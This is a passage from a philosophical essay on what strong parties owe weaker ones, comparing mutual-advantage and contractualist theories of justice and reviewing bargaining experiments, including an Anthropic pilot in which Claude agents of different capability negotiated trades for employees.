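| 3 | 0.43 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 6.5 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 7 | no discount factor is high enough | not even certain discovery is enough |

At first, Nora will share with helpless partners even if others would rarely hear of a refusal. As she grows more independent, her neighbours have to watch her more closely to keep her sharing. Once she can get 7 points a round as an outcast, they have no more influence over her than farmer B had over farmer A after the barn was finished.

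The neighbours may also lose a lot by punishing Nora. When an active recipient rejects a half share, she destroys something worth 7 to herself. People already took this loss when they punished any guilty provider, but they will face it far more often if Nora comes to produce most of the village's food. A hungry villager would be tempted to accept Nora's bread whatever Nora had done to someone else.

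If Nora is only one provider among many, the vulnerable lose little when she stops sharing, because the other providers still need one another and will keep punishing any of them who refuse to share. If she produces most of the food, the vulnerable lose most of what they had. The ordinary villagers may then become vulnerable too. They can still help one another, but if they can neither add to what Nora has nor threaten it, they are in the same position with her that vulnerable people were in with them. Vulnerability in this debate depends on what the other party needs, so a person can become vulnerable without losing any ability.

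The villagers may still blame Nora for breaking a rule after she stops needing them. Sugden argues that people come to see a rule as a moral obligation when everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to, and each person who follows it wants everyone else to follow it too. He doesn't require that each person benefit from following it, so the villagers' blame may be sincere even if the rule no longer benefits Nora. But it will affect her behaviour only if she cares what they think. If she no longer minds whether the others keep the rule, Sugden's conditions no longer fully hold.

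The vulnerable can also lose their protection when every provider still needs the others. Suppose the providers agree that refusing to share with a permanently inactive person no longer makes anyone guilty. Each provider then averages 7.3 points a round instead of 7. They still punish anyone who neglects a sick contributor, so they continue to cooperate with each other, but each has a selfish reason to stop sharing with the people they have excluded. They could even agree to punish anyone who shares with the excluded people. Community enforcement works equally well for protecting inactive people or excluding them, depending on what the providers choose to punish.

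An established rule of sharing with everyone is somewhat stable, because a provider who abandons it before the others do will suffer for it. If she would get only 3 points a round as an outcast, and her discount factor is 0.9, she needs to be about 92 percent sure that the others will tolerate her refusal before refusing to share is worthwhile. If she could get 6 points, she needs to be only about 67 percent sure. As providers become more independent of one another, each has less to fear from being the first to stop sharing, so it becomes easier for them to abandon the vulnerable together.

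## What do contractualists object to, and what do prudential theorists answer?

When the providers in Vanderschraaf's game agree to abandon people who will never contribute, a strict mutual advantage theorist can't call the agreement unjust. Contractualists think this shows that the theory isn't about justice, because a party's strength should make no difference to what it may claim. Prudential theorists, who derive moral rules from each party's own goals, reply that contractualists assume people's equality instead of arguing for it, and that a strong party has no reason to take that equality into account.

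### Rawls and the two musicians

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide playing time between Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who disturb each other when they play. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither did, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

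Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), changes the instruments. In his version, Matthew is a jazz drummer, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke is playing. By the same method, it is fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he likes. "Clearly something has gone wrong", Rawls says. The drummer is no stronger than the trumpeter, but he gets every evening he wants because nothing Luke can offer, including silence, is of any value to him.

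Rawls objects that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. Principles of justice have to rank people's competing claims, and a fight could do that too, but people accept these principles to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. Ranking claims by who can intimidate whom would defeat this purpose.

Rawls excludes threats by having people choose principles in an imaginary *original position*, behind a *veil of ignorance* that hides each person's wealth, intelligence and strength. A person who didn't know whether she was the miller with guards or the grower whose field he could seize would have little reason to choose a rule that let him seize it.

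In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan refuses to assume that people are equal. He says that the facts could refute any theory of rights that depends on their being equal. He also thinks that reasoning *as if* they were equal takes more moral assumptions than his own approach, which tries to show that even unequal people would agree on a system of rights.

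Rawls could grant part of this. He writes "I assume" when he rules out threat advantage, and he defends such conditions by how reasonable the whole theory is, not by the meaning of the word "justice". He also says that egoism matters to philosophy as a challenge to every conception of right, not as one more conception. So his argument gives good grounds for saying that dividing things by threat isn't just, but it doesn't explain why a drummer who can play every evening should care.

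In his later work, Rawls compares the terms of cooperation with an equal division. He rejected comparisons with what people have now because past injustice may have given some of them more bargaining power, as Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Suppose the miller and the grower would get 30 sacks each under an equal division, which gives neither much reason to work hard. Three other schemes reward the miller for extra effort. The miller would get 55 sacks and the grower 40 under the first, 80 and 35 under the second, and 100 and 31 under the third. Rawls's *difference principle* requires the scheme that gives the worse-off party the most, which is the first.

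All three schemes leave both of them better off than an equal division would. Otsuka therefore argues that mutual benefit alone can't single out the difference principle, even from an equal baseline, and that Rawls needs some further reason to favour the grower. The miller will also want a further reason, because if he already has 100 sacks, he loses 45 under Rawls's terms. Those terms benefit him only compared with an equal division, which he has no prudent reason to treat as the starting point.

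### Barry's two theories of justice

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that Hume and Rawls had each mixed mutual advantage theory with a second theory, *justice as impartiality*, and that the two can't be combined. As Nielsen (1994) explains in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, mutually advantageous rules must reflect bargaining power, because a party with the power to get more would have an incentive to upset them. Under justice as impartiality, people keep the rules because they think what happens to others matters in itself. Just terms are those that rational people would agree on if they couldn't turn bargaining power into advantage.

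Nielsen draws on Barry and two other philosophers, Will Kymlicka and Allen Buchanan, for a case against mutual advantage that runs roughly as follows:

- If people keep rules only for their own advantage, the terms must follow bargaining power.
- Some people have so little bargaining power that they would gain by accepting subsistence wages, harsh child labour or even slavery.
- Such terms are unjust, even when both sides gain by them.
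- So a theory that allows any mutually advantageous terms is not a theory of justice.

A prudential theorist can reply that the strong would never gain from bargains this harsh, because desperate people won't stick to them. Nielsen calls this a chancy empirical claim, since a powerful class may be secure for a long time. The claim also becomes less plausible as the gap in power widens. A mill owner has to worry about angry workers if they can burn the mill, but much less if the mill is fireproof and well guarded.

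The other reply rejects the third premise, as Gauthier's distrust of moral intuitions would allow him to do. Kymlicka says that, by everyday moral standards, mutual advantage is an alternative to justice rather than another account of it. A determined Hobbesian can agree and ask why anyone should accept those standards.

### James Buchanan on renegotiation and slavery

James Buchanan accepts that the terms of an agreement will depend on relative power, and works out what they would be. Before any agreement, each person puts some effort into producing goods, some into guarding them and some into taking other people's. They settle into a *natural distribution*, in which nobody can do better by dividing their effort differently. Since taking and guarding produce nothing, everyone can gain from an agreement to do less of both.

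In the following chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan gives an example in which A has 10 units in the natural distribution and B has 2. They agree to disarm and each gains 5, leaving them with 15 and 7. Years later, their relative strengths have shifted, and A thinks a return to fighting would leave them with 6 each. Neither has broken the agreement, but A can see that 15 to 7 no longer fits what each could get by force. A may willingly accept 13 to 9 to make what he keeps more secure. Buchanan argues that people are more likely to keep to existing terms when those terms are close to what they could expect from a fresh negotiation.

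Now suppose that A grows stronger instead, until fighting would leave him with 16 and B with nothing. A would do better by fighting than by keeping his 15, so he will want new terms. At peace they still have 22 units between them, 6 more than if they fought, and splitting the 6 equally gives A 19 and B 3. B has kept every promise and works as hard as before, but he loses more than half his income. If A ever becomes able to take all 22 by force, he will have no prudent reason to leave B anything.

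The original inequality may be much greater than 10 to 2. In *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan says some people might be able to eliminate the others, but might prefer to let them work and then seize nearly everything they make. The agreement to disarm could then be "something similar to the slave contract". The weak would work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence, which might be more than they could keep by fighting. The strong would save the effort of raiding them. Buchanan admits this is a somewhat tortuous way to interpret slavery, and says he includes it to make his analysis fully general.

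Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, objects that because Buchanan wanted reforms to have everyone's consent, abolishing slavery would require the consent of the slaveowners. Meadowcroft thinks Buchanan could have avoided this by adding a right of exit, to separate exchanges that people are free to leave from those that rest on force. A slave with this right and some land to go to could insist on at least what he could make by himself. But someone would have to stop the owner from dragging him back, and the owner has no prudential reason to grant the right.

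Even the slave contract depends on need, because the strong offer it only if they want the work. A party that could do all the work itself might ignore the weak, but if they occupied land it wanted, Buchanan's other possibility, eliminating them, would become more attractive. Need can thus keep people alive on terrible terms, and they may be in more danger once it ends.

### Does justice depend on what people contribute?

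Allen Buchanan, whose view is nearly the opposite of James Buchanan's, argued in 1990 that philosophers should distinguish *justice as reciprocity* from *subject-centred justice*. Justice as reciprocity bases people's claims on what they can contribute to cooperation, while subject-centred justice bases them on other characteristics, such as being able to suffer or having plans for their lives.

The orchard example shows the appeal of the subject-centred view. Ben was the same man, with the same needs, before and after Ana bought her van, and it would be odd if her purchase had cancelled his rights. A prudential theorist might reply that people lose business in similar ways in every market. Candle-makers, for example, lost customers to electric light and had no right to keep them. This reply seems correct about the money Ben used to earn by hauling Ana's apples. It is less convincing about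 the lane, because Ana would be shutting him in, not merely declining to hire him.

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that even Rawls keeps too much of the bargaining picture. Rawls writes that first principles "always hold (under the circumstances of justice)", and those circumstances include rough equality. According to Wolf's *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice* (2023), Rawls's choosers also represent only people who can cooperate productively over a complete life. They don't know whether they will be rich or clever, but they know that they will be able to contribute. They therefore have a reason to leave out lifelong dependents, just as healthy people have a reason to form their own insurance pool to keep premiums down.

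The same gap could leave everyone unprotected against a powerful enough party. The veil hides who is stronger, but only among people who are already roughly equal. If one party were so strong that nobody else could add anything to what it had, the two sides would no longer be in Hume's circumstances of justice, so the veil would not apply between them.

Defenders of Rawls deny that he made justice depend on usefulness. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, reports Samuel Freeman's reply that Rawls always meant mutual benefit compared with a fair baseline. Freeman also says Rawls thought we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not they can help us or retaliate. This protects a person who can't work but can understand fairness. Nussbaum objects that it still seems to leave out people with serious mental impairments. Freeman replies that Rawls called the capacity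 sufficient for being owed justice, not necessary.

Wolf would drop Hume's conditions as the test of whose interests the choosers represent, and have them represent everyone who can make a claim of justice. Rawls's theory would then cover a party that needed nobody. But including more people may lower what each can demand. Nussbaum herself recognises that bringing disability into Rawls's theory might mean replacing the difference principle with an "ample social minimum", and Lister doubts that this is an accident. The weaker party might get a guaranteed minimum but no claim to a fair share above it.

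### Can weakness make an objection count for less?

Scanlon's theory needs no veil of ignorance, because the people in it know who they are and ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a proposed principle. The force of a person's objection depends largely on what the principle would do to that person, and not on whether they could cause trouble if ignored.

The lord's new machine gets 30 sacks from his land without the farming family, who need 10 sacks to live. The family would starve under a principle that let him keep everything, but he would still have 20 sacks under one that required him to leave them enough to live on. Their objection to the first principle is clearly stronger than his objection to the second, even though they can no longer help or harm him. They couldn't insist on 25 sacks, though, because he could reasonably reject a principle that took so much from him to give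 them more than they needed. Scanlon's test protects the weak without giving them everything they ask for, and it leaves a great deal to judgment about how much each side's loss matters.

Nielsen reports that Kymlicka thinks agreement is the wrong foundation even for impartial justice, because we have obligations to babies and it makes no sense to talk of reaching an agreement with a baby. Scanlon had argued that it makes sense to talk of justifying ourselves to a creature that can feel pain, since it has a point of view. Kymlicka answers that a baby matters because its life can go better or worse, whether or not anyone could justify anything to it. A party that found human reasoning as limited as we find a baby's might conclude that it did not need to justify itself to people. Kymlicka's view would rule out that conclusion, because people's lives could still go better or worse.

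### The wrong reason for decency

Contractualists object to prudential reasoning even when it recommends the right act. Suppose Ana leaves the lane clear because Carol, whom she still needs, is watching how she treats Ben. In their view, blocking the lane would be wrong because of what it would do to Ben, but Ana's reason for leaving it clear is what Carol might do to her.

Nielsen concludes from this sort of case that the two traditions address different questions. Impartiality is an account of what justice is, and mutual advantage gives a selfish person a motive to do what justice requires. Following W. D. Falk, he calls the second problem one of "goading" and not "guiding." On this reading, a Hobbesian who shows that acting justly is in our interest has done something useful, but hasn't explained what justice is.

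The complaint concerns Ana's conduct as well as her conscience. If Carol moves away, Ana loses her reason for keeping the lane clear, while the reason that concerns Ben remains for as long as he uses it. So two people who behave identically now may behave very differently once the stronger one has nothing to lose.

Gauthier expects fair partners to be fond of each other, which partly answers the objection, because Ana could then keep the lane clear for Ben's sake. The contractualist will still object that Gauthier justifies Ana's fondness by what she gains from it.

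James Buchanan offers a more cynical answer in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. People who demand reform in the name of justice may be following their own interests without realising it. He suggests this partly explains why the heirs of wealthy families so often seem more concerned with justice than other people. They own more than they could keep in a real struggle, so they protect themselves by giving some of it up.

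Buchanan expects owners of land and other property to favour such concessions more than people whose wealth comes from their own skills, because property can change hands in a struggle while a skill stays with the person who has it. If he is right, a party whose power lay in its own abilities would feel little of this pressure to be just. But his explanation shows only why some people argue for justice, not that their arguments are bad.

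### Why should the strong comply?

The prudential theorist's main challenge is that a strong party has no reason to treat weaker people as equals if it is indifferent to them. Prudential theorists hold that people have a reason to do something only if it satisfies one of their desires or serves their interests, and that treating weaker people as equals does neither for such a party.

Barry attacks the first premise. In the passages Nielsen quotes, Barry says that equating rationality with self-interest is pure assertion, so he may as well assert that it is equally rational to care about what one can defend impartially. He admits that he can't prove this, but points out that nearly everyone cares about defending their actions by something other than power. Nielsen concludes that reason permits people to be just but doesn't require it, since an egoist need not contradict himself or be mistaken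 about any fact.

This may be enough between two human beings, because most people care about justice and can go on caring without being irrational. It reassures the weaker party less when the stronger one doesn't care about justice. Barry's evidence is about what people generally care about, so it can't show what a very different agent has reason to do.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon says that living by principles others could not reasonably reject puts us in a relation of *mutual recognition* with them, which he thinks is worth having for its own sake. He compares it with friendship. Someone who is loyal only for the pleasures of having friends has misunderstood what a friend is, but we can still explain why friendship is good. Scanlon's account therefore avoids the wrong-reason complaint, because the value lies in Ana's relation to Ben and not in a reward she gets for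 leaving him alone.

This value needn't shrink as Ana grows stronger. If she cares about being able to justify herself to Ben, she has as much reason to keep the lane clear after buying the van as before. Aristotle thought even a self-sufficient man would want friends, and such a man might want this relation too.

But a strong party may not want mutual recognition at all. Scanlon doesn't think reasons depend on desires, so he can say this party is overlooking something valuable, like someone who sees no point in friendship. He may be right, but the party could carry on as before without losing anything it cares about. His answer can persuade the party only if it already values mutual recognition or can come to value it. One hope behind training AI systems on contractualist reasoning is that they will value it.

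Prudential theorists often present motivation as their great advantage over contractualists, and it is when the parties need each other. But they can't offer a motive to a party that neither needs nor fears anyone. When A can take all 22 units by force, James Buchanan can't give him a reason to leave any for B. The contractualist can't move an indifferent A either, but can still say that A wrongs B by taking everything. A prudential theorist may think this verdict matters very little if the strong will ignore it. It could still matter to everyone else, especially while they can influence who becomes strong and what the strong will care about.

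### Reciprocity as a relation between equals

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a position in Rawls between egoism and strict impartiality. On this view, people are committed to treating well those who treat them well, on principle rather than as a strategy. Barry replied that this still leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer in return.

Lister answers that the purpose of reciprocity is to create a relationship in which each person recognises the other as an equal. He thinks people create this relationship when they share the products of their work fairly. One side can't create it alone, so we don't owe fair shares to people who would refuse to share with us. But someone who is unable to contribute shows us no disrespect, unlike someone who is unwilling. A severely disabled person therefore has the same claim on the benefits of cooperation as anyone else, even if he can't contribute.

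Lister applies a similar test to rich and poor countries, asking whether the poor ones would share fairly if the positions were reversed. A weaker party can meet this condition without having anything the stronger one wants, so it would keep its claim even if the stronger party stopped needing it. But the condition is hard to check, and a stronger party that doesn't want to share could easily persuade itself that the weaker one would have behaved worse.

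This condition applies only to duties to share fairly. Lister doesn't think reciprocity affects our duties not to murder or torture people, or to save them from starving or drowning when we can do so without much sacrifice. The lord would therefore have a duty not to let the farming family starve. But these duties wouldn't entitle anyone to a share of what an independent party makes by itself, so a strong party could reduce what it owed by no longer working with others. Parties that continued to deal with each other would have a duty to help set up fair institutions to govern their dealings.

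Lister accepts that creatures wholly incapable of recognising others as equals are owed humane treatment but not justice, which is close to Hume's view of powerless creatures. But Hume excluded them from justice because they were too weak to make their resentment felt, and a party can become weak in that sense merely because its neighbour grows stronger. On Lister's view, people who can understand fairness are still owed justice however much more powerful another party becomes. Like Scanlon, though, he relies on the value of a relationship, and a party that sees no value in it will not be motivated by it.

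The table compares these views on what a party that neither needs nor fears anyone would owe weaker people, and what could lead it to comply.

| View | What it owes them | What could lead it to comply |
|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan's bargaining | Nothing, once it could take everything by force | Nothing |
| Rawls | Terms that ignore who is stronger, unless justice requires rough equality of power | A sense of justice |
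| Barry and Allen Buchanan | Equal consideration, whatever they contribute | A belief that other people's interests matter in themselves |
| Scanlon | Treatment under principles they could not reasonably reject | Valuing mutual recognition |
| Lister | No serious harm, and rescue at little cost; fair shares of anything they produce together | Valuing a relationship between equals |

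## How do people and AI agents treat weaker counterparts in experiments?

Barry, Scanlon and Lister each hope that a strong party will care about justice, or about its relation to weaker people, for its own sake. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how much people do by giving one player money to share with another and varying what the second player can do about a bad offer.

### The power to refuse

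In the *ultimatum game*, which Werner Güth and two colleagues developed in 1982, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a recipient. If the recipient accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, both get nothing. A recipient who cared only about money would accept one dollar out of a hundred, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more than that.

In ultimatum games, proposers generally offer an equal split, according to *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004). Recipients often reject much lower offers. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of the Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30 percent.

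In the *ultimatum game*, the recipient can refuse the proposer's offer and leave both with nothing, so he may make a fair offer because he cares about her or only because he fears a refusal. In the *dictator game*, she has no say, and a proposer who cared only about his own payoff would keep all the money. The difference between what proposers give in the two games roughly measures how much of their fairness depends on the recipient's power to refuse.

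### Making a refusal cheaper

The ultimatum and dictator games are extremes, and most stronger parties are somewhere in between. *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) varied how much a refusal destroys, using a number called delta that multiplies both players' shares if the recipient refuses. Suleiman calls delta a discounting factor, but it doesn't discount the value of future rounds. When delta is 0, a refusal destroys everything, as in the ultimatum game. When it is 0.9, a refusal destroys a tenth of each share, and when it is 1, a refusal has no effect and the proposer is a dictator.

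Offers in Suleiman's experiment tended to fall as delta rose. Purely selfish players would ignore delta, because at any value below 1 the recipient loses money by refusing and so should accept any offer.

Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf tested whether everyone lowers their offers in this way. They first had 183 first-year students in Leiden each choose nine times between ways of dividing points with a stranger. A typical choice had three options: 500 points each; 560 for the student and 300 for the stranger; or 500 for the student and 100 for the stranger. Of the students who chose consistently enough to classify, 89 mostly preferred equal splits and 71 mostly preferred to earn as much as possible or to finish ahead.

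All the students then acted as proposers with 100 chips, worth about $4 in all. The table gives their average offers.

| | Refusal destroys everything | Refusal destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred equal splits | 48.38 | 44.80 |
| Students who favoured themselves | 45.78 | 31.72 |
| Both groups | 47.30 | 38.65 |

The small drop among the students who preferred equal splits could be chance. The self-interested students cut their offers by almost a third. They thought their partners would be unhappy and fairly likely to refuse, but a refusal would hardly have hurt the students themselves. A student who offers 32 chips keeps 68 if his partner accepts and 61 if his partner refuses. An accepted offer of 46 chips, which was typical when a refusal destroyed everything, would leave him only 54.

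When a refusal destroyed everything, the two groups made nearly the same offers. A partner who is fair while he needs you may be acting out of fairness or self-interest, so you can infer little from his conduct about what he will do later. The students' earlier choices between splits, made when the stranger could not respond, predicted their behaviour much better.

In these games, a high delta also lets the recipient keep most of her own share when she refuses, which isn't usually the case when a trading partner becomes independent. Nicholas and Rai, in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?*, used rules closer to Ana's position after she bought her van. In their experiment, 120 students in Australia played in pairs with 30 Australian dollars to divide. If the recipient refused, she got nothing and the proposer kept a fixed sum, called his disagreement point, which was 0, 12,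 18, 23, 27 or 30 dollars depending on the round. At 30 dollars he doesn't need her agreement, because he gets the full amount if she refuses.

Each recipient also stated the smallest offer she would accept at each level. Once the proposer could keep enough without her agreement, the average offer fell below the average minimum, and proposers who cared only about their own earnings offered less than the others. In a second version with 110 students, the recipient could take 10 dollars at the start instead of bargaining. The broad pattern was the same among those who bargained.

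The recipients' demands fell more slowly than the offers. Holding out for more is expensive for recipients who are losing leverage, because under these rules each refusal leaves them with nothing and costs the proposer less and less. It may not be entirely a mistake, though, since some people will pay to show that they object to an offer, even when doing so changes nothing.

### Resisting as a group

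Hobbes thought the weak could make up for their weakness by joining together. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, tested how much this helps them. They put 256 students in Finland into groups of four, each with one proposer and three responders, for 20 rounds. In each round the proposer divided 100 points, keeping up to 70 and splitting the rest equally among the responders, so each responder got at least 10.

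From the third round on, each responder in most groups could contribute up to 10 points to a common pot. The more points in the pot, the more likely the proposer was to lose his whole share for that round. The responders kept their own shares, minus what they had contributed. Each therefore had a reason to leave the contributing to the other two, as in the growers' coalition against the miller. The four conditions differed in how many points it took to resist successfully, and in one the responders could not resist at all.

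| Resistance | Proposer kept | Each responder received | What proposers later called a fair amount to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.18 | 21.94 | 29.70 |
| Medium | 37.38 | 20.88 | 30.00 |
| Hard | 47.63 | 17.46 | 37.81 |
| Impossible | 48.82 | 17.06 | 44.93 |

When resistance was easy, responders came fairly close to the 25 points that an equal division would have given everyone. Proposers became more generous as soon as they learned about the pot, before they had lost a share. But when resistance was hard, responders with the right to resist earned less than half a point more per round than those without it. They resisted successfully only 5 times across 16 groups, compared with 120 times across 20 groups in the easy condition. They also contributed more to the pot than responders in the easy condition did, and they grew more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on.

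The last column of the table is more worrying. After the game, proposers whom responders could easily resist said it was fair to keep about 30 points, while proposers whom nobody could resist said about 45. The responders' answers ranged only from 30 to 36 and did not rise with the proposer's power. Answers varied a lot within each condition, and some proposers may have been excusing what they had already done. Still, if power changes what the powerful consider fair, people who developed a sense of fairness under mutual need may gradually change it once the need is gone, even if they sincerely value fairness for itself, as Gauthier hoped they would.

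Unequal resources can also undermine cooperation when no one has the power to punish. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues tested their model of unequal incomes on real players. Cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players had larger incomes, and groups did best when the more productive players did.

### Do powerless people get more than nearly powerless ones?

In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues found that proposers lowered their offers as power shifted in their favour, but offers rose again when recipients had no power at all, as in the dictator game. They argue that facing a helpless person changes how proposers see the situation and makes them feel responsible for that person. Recipients didn't expect this. They preferred having more power to having less, especially when the alternative was having none. Nicholas and Rai cite an earlier study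 by van Dijk and Vermunt (2000) as also finding that dictators become more concerned about a recipient who can't influence the outcome.

This pattern fits Hume's expectation that humanity would govern how we treat creatures too weak to resist, but he didn't consider those with slightly more power. If the finding is right, the weaker party may do worst shortly before the stronger one becomes completely independent of her, when she has too little leverage to bargain but enough that nobody feels responsible for her.

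Later evidence for this bonus is weak. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016) told 156 students that a partner could have divided 20 chips himself but had trusted them to divide 60 instead. The partner could then reject the division. Depending on the condition, rejection would destroy all the chips, destroy half, or change nothing, and the students gave him an average of 27.83, 25.43 and 27.67 chips respectively. He received least when he could destroy half, as Handgraaf and colleagues would expect, but the gap is only about 2 chips, and differences at least this large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The students may also have been returning a favour, which would hide any effect of power.

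In two other experiments, by contrast, weaker counterparts received less. In Gordon and Puurtinen's groups, the responders who could not resist received the least, though only slightly less than those who found it hard to resist. Klempt and Pull (2009), in *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, compared the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a game in between, where the recipient can refuse but must decide without seeing the offer. Proposers were more generous when the recipient had more power to refuse.

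The next table expresses the average amounts from three of these studies as a percentage of an equal share.

| Study | Most recipient power | In between | No power |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Dijk and colleagues (2004), ultimatum game | 95 | 77 | not tested |
| van Dijk and colleagues (2016), after a partner's trust | 93 | 85 | 92 |
| Gordon and Puurtinen, groups of four | 88 | 84 and 70 | 68 |

None of the later experiments exactly repeats the 2008 one, so the bonus may be real in some settings, such as when one person faces one helpless stranger. But a weaker party would be unwise to give up its last leverage in the hope of getting the bonus.

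There is better evidence that powerless people receive much more than nothing. In Gordon and Puurtinen's experiment, proposers whom no one could oppose could have kept 70 points but kept 49 on average. People also tend to underestimate this restraint. In another experiment by van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues, 84 students chose whether to hand over chips to a partner, who would then propose how to divide them. When the students could destroy all the chips by rejecting the division, 81 percent handed them over, but only 50 percent did when they would have no say. Without a say, they expected to get back about 16 chips out of 60, whereas students in the partner's role gave nearly 28.

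### Observers, merit and small sums

In dictator games, givers may think of their reputation even when the recipient can do nothing, because a researcher will see what they gave. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues prevented even the experimenter from finding out who had given what. This produced by far their largest number of selfish offers, and more than anyone had reported before. They concluded that people give in these games mainly because of what they expect from others, and only secondarily because they privately prefer equality.

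Their arrangement comes about as close as a laboratory can to Glaucon's ring, and the result partly supports him. The students in Leiden who gave away nearly half their chips almost all understood that their decisions were anonymous. But they may have taken this to mean only that their partner wouldn't know who they were, in which case they could still have thought the researchers were watching.

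A party that has earned its power might also feel entitled to keep more, as Ana might after paying for her own van. Hoffman and colleagues reported this effect among proposers who had won their role instead of getting it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* describes three later experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, that did not replicate it. This is reassuring about people who earn their power, but it is also a reason to be cautious about any surprising result in this literature that rests on one or two studies.

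Some proposers do more than make a fair offer. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers decide whether the recipient could refuse their offer. A proposer who wants control over the money should not allow refusal, whether he is selfish or means to be fair, but a majority allowed it. This gave the recipient the standing to object that Hume's creatures lacked. These proposers probably risked little, since someone who already means to offer half has little reason to fear a refusal.

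In most of these experiments, being fair cost participants little money. The 60 chips in Leiden were worth 6 euros, and the researchers supplied the money. Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues note that people make remarkably similar offers in ultimatum games with small and large stakes, although at least one study found otherwise. That makes the small stakes less of a concern, but all these games end within an hour. The lord with the new machine would have to give up 24 sacks of grain every year to keep his promise to the farming family, and no participant in these experiments had to make a sacrifice that large or for that long.

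### When the weaker side cannot tell

A recipient can punish a bad offer only if she knows it is bad. In another of their experiments, van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf told 108 students in Maastricht that each chip was worth twice as much to them as to the recipient. To divide the money equally, a proposer would have to give about 67 of his 100 chips. Students who thought the recipient knew about the difference gave 59 on average, and those who thought she didn't know gave 51, which would look to her like a nearly even split.

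Again, the change came from the self-interested students, whose offers dropped from 58 chips to 43. Offers from those who preferred equal splits went from 59 to 56. So ignorance can weaken the weaker party's position in much the same way as losing the power to refuse.

Weaker parties can exploit ignorance too. In the experiments in *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, recipients used deception to get better offers, and more of them did so when they had little power, because they were worried about a low offer. If a weaker party lies because it has no better way to protect itself, the stronger party has another reason not to trust it.

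### AI agents at a flea market

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office each got a budget of $100 and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. A Claude agent then represented each of them in an online market, where it posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employee. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

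Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and nobody knew who had which. Because the weaker agents were assigned at random, the mixed runs can show how a gap in bargaining skill affects results when the people and their belongings stay the same.

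- People with Opus completed about 2 more deals than people with Haiku. Across the four runs, a person took part in between 5 and 6 deals on average, so this is a large difference.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20.
- A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was.

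Adding the two price effects suggests that an item would cost about $5 more, a quarter of the average price, when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That comparison is less reliable because the goods traded may have differed between the two groups. Even the estimates for the same item may be somewhat high, since the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

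The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. By then they had seen the results of all four runs, but not which model had produced them. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, and a few dollars may not have mattered much to them. But people who can't see that their agent is losing won't replace it or complain about the terms, so they are in a similar position to the recipients in Maastricht who didn't know what the chips were worth.

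Anthropic describes the market as a pilot with volunteers from its own staff. It mentions that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation, so the larger model's advantage is probably not limited to one office.

The experiment provides much less evidence of how an AI system would treat a weaker party if it were free to choose. A Claude agent was spending someone else's money, whereas a proposer in Leiden decided for himself what to give away, so an agent that drove a hard bargain with Haiku was doing its job. Some employees asked for a friendly approach and others for an aggressive one, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once Anthropic allowed for the seller's asking price. Perhaps Claude's training limits how hard it will haggle, or perhaps aggressive instructions don't help much in a market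 like this. However, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that people's instructions to their agents affect the results.

A more skilled agent also needed its partner just as much as a less skilled one did. Suppose the owner of the bicycle would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80, so that their cooperative surplus is $50. With Haiku selling at $38, the owner gets $8 of the surplus, and with Opus selling at $65, she gets $35. The weaker agent costs her $27, but she is still better off than if she had kept the bicycle. The buyer's agent, however skilled, could not get the bicycle unless hers agreed, and if hers refused, she would be no worse off than before.

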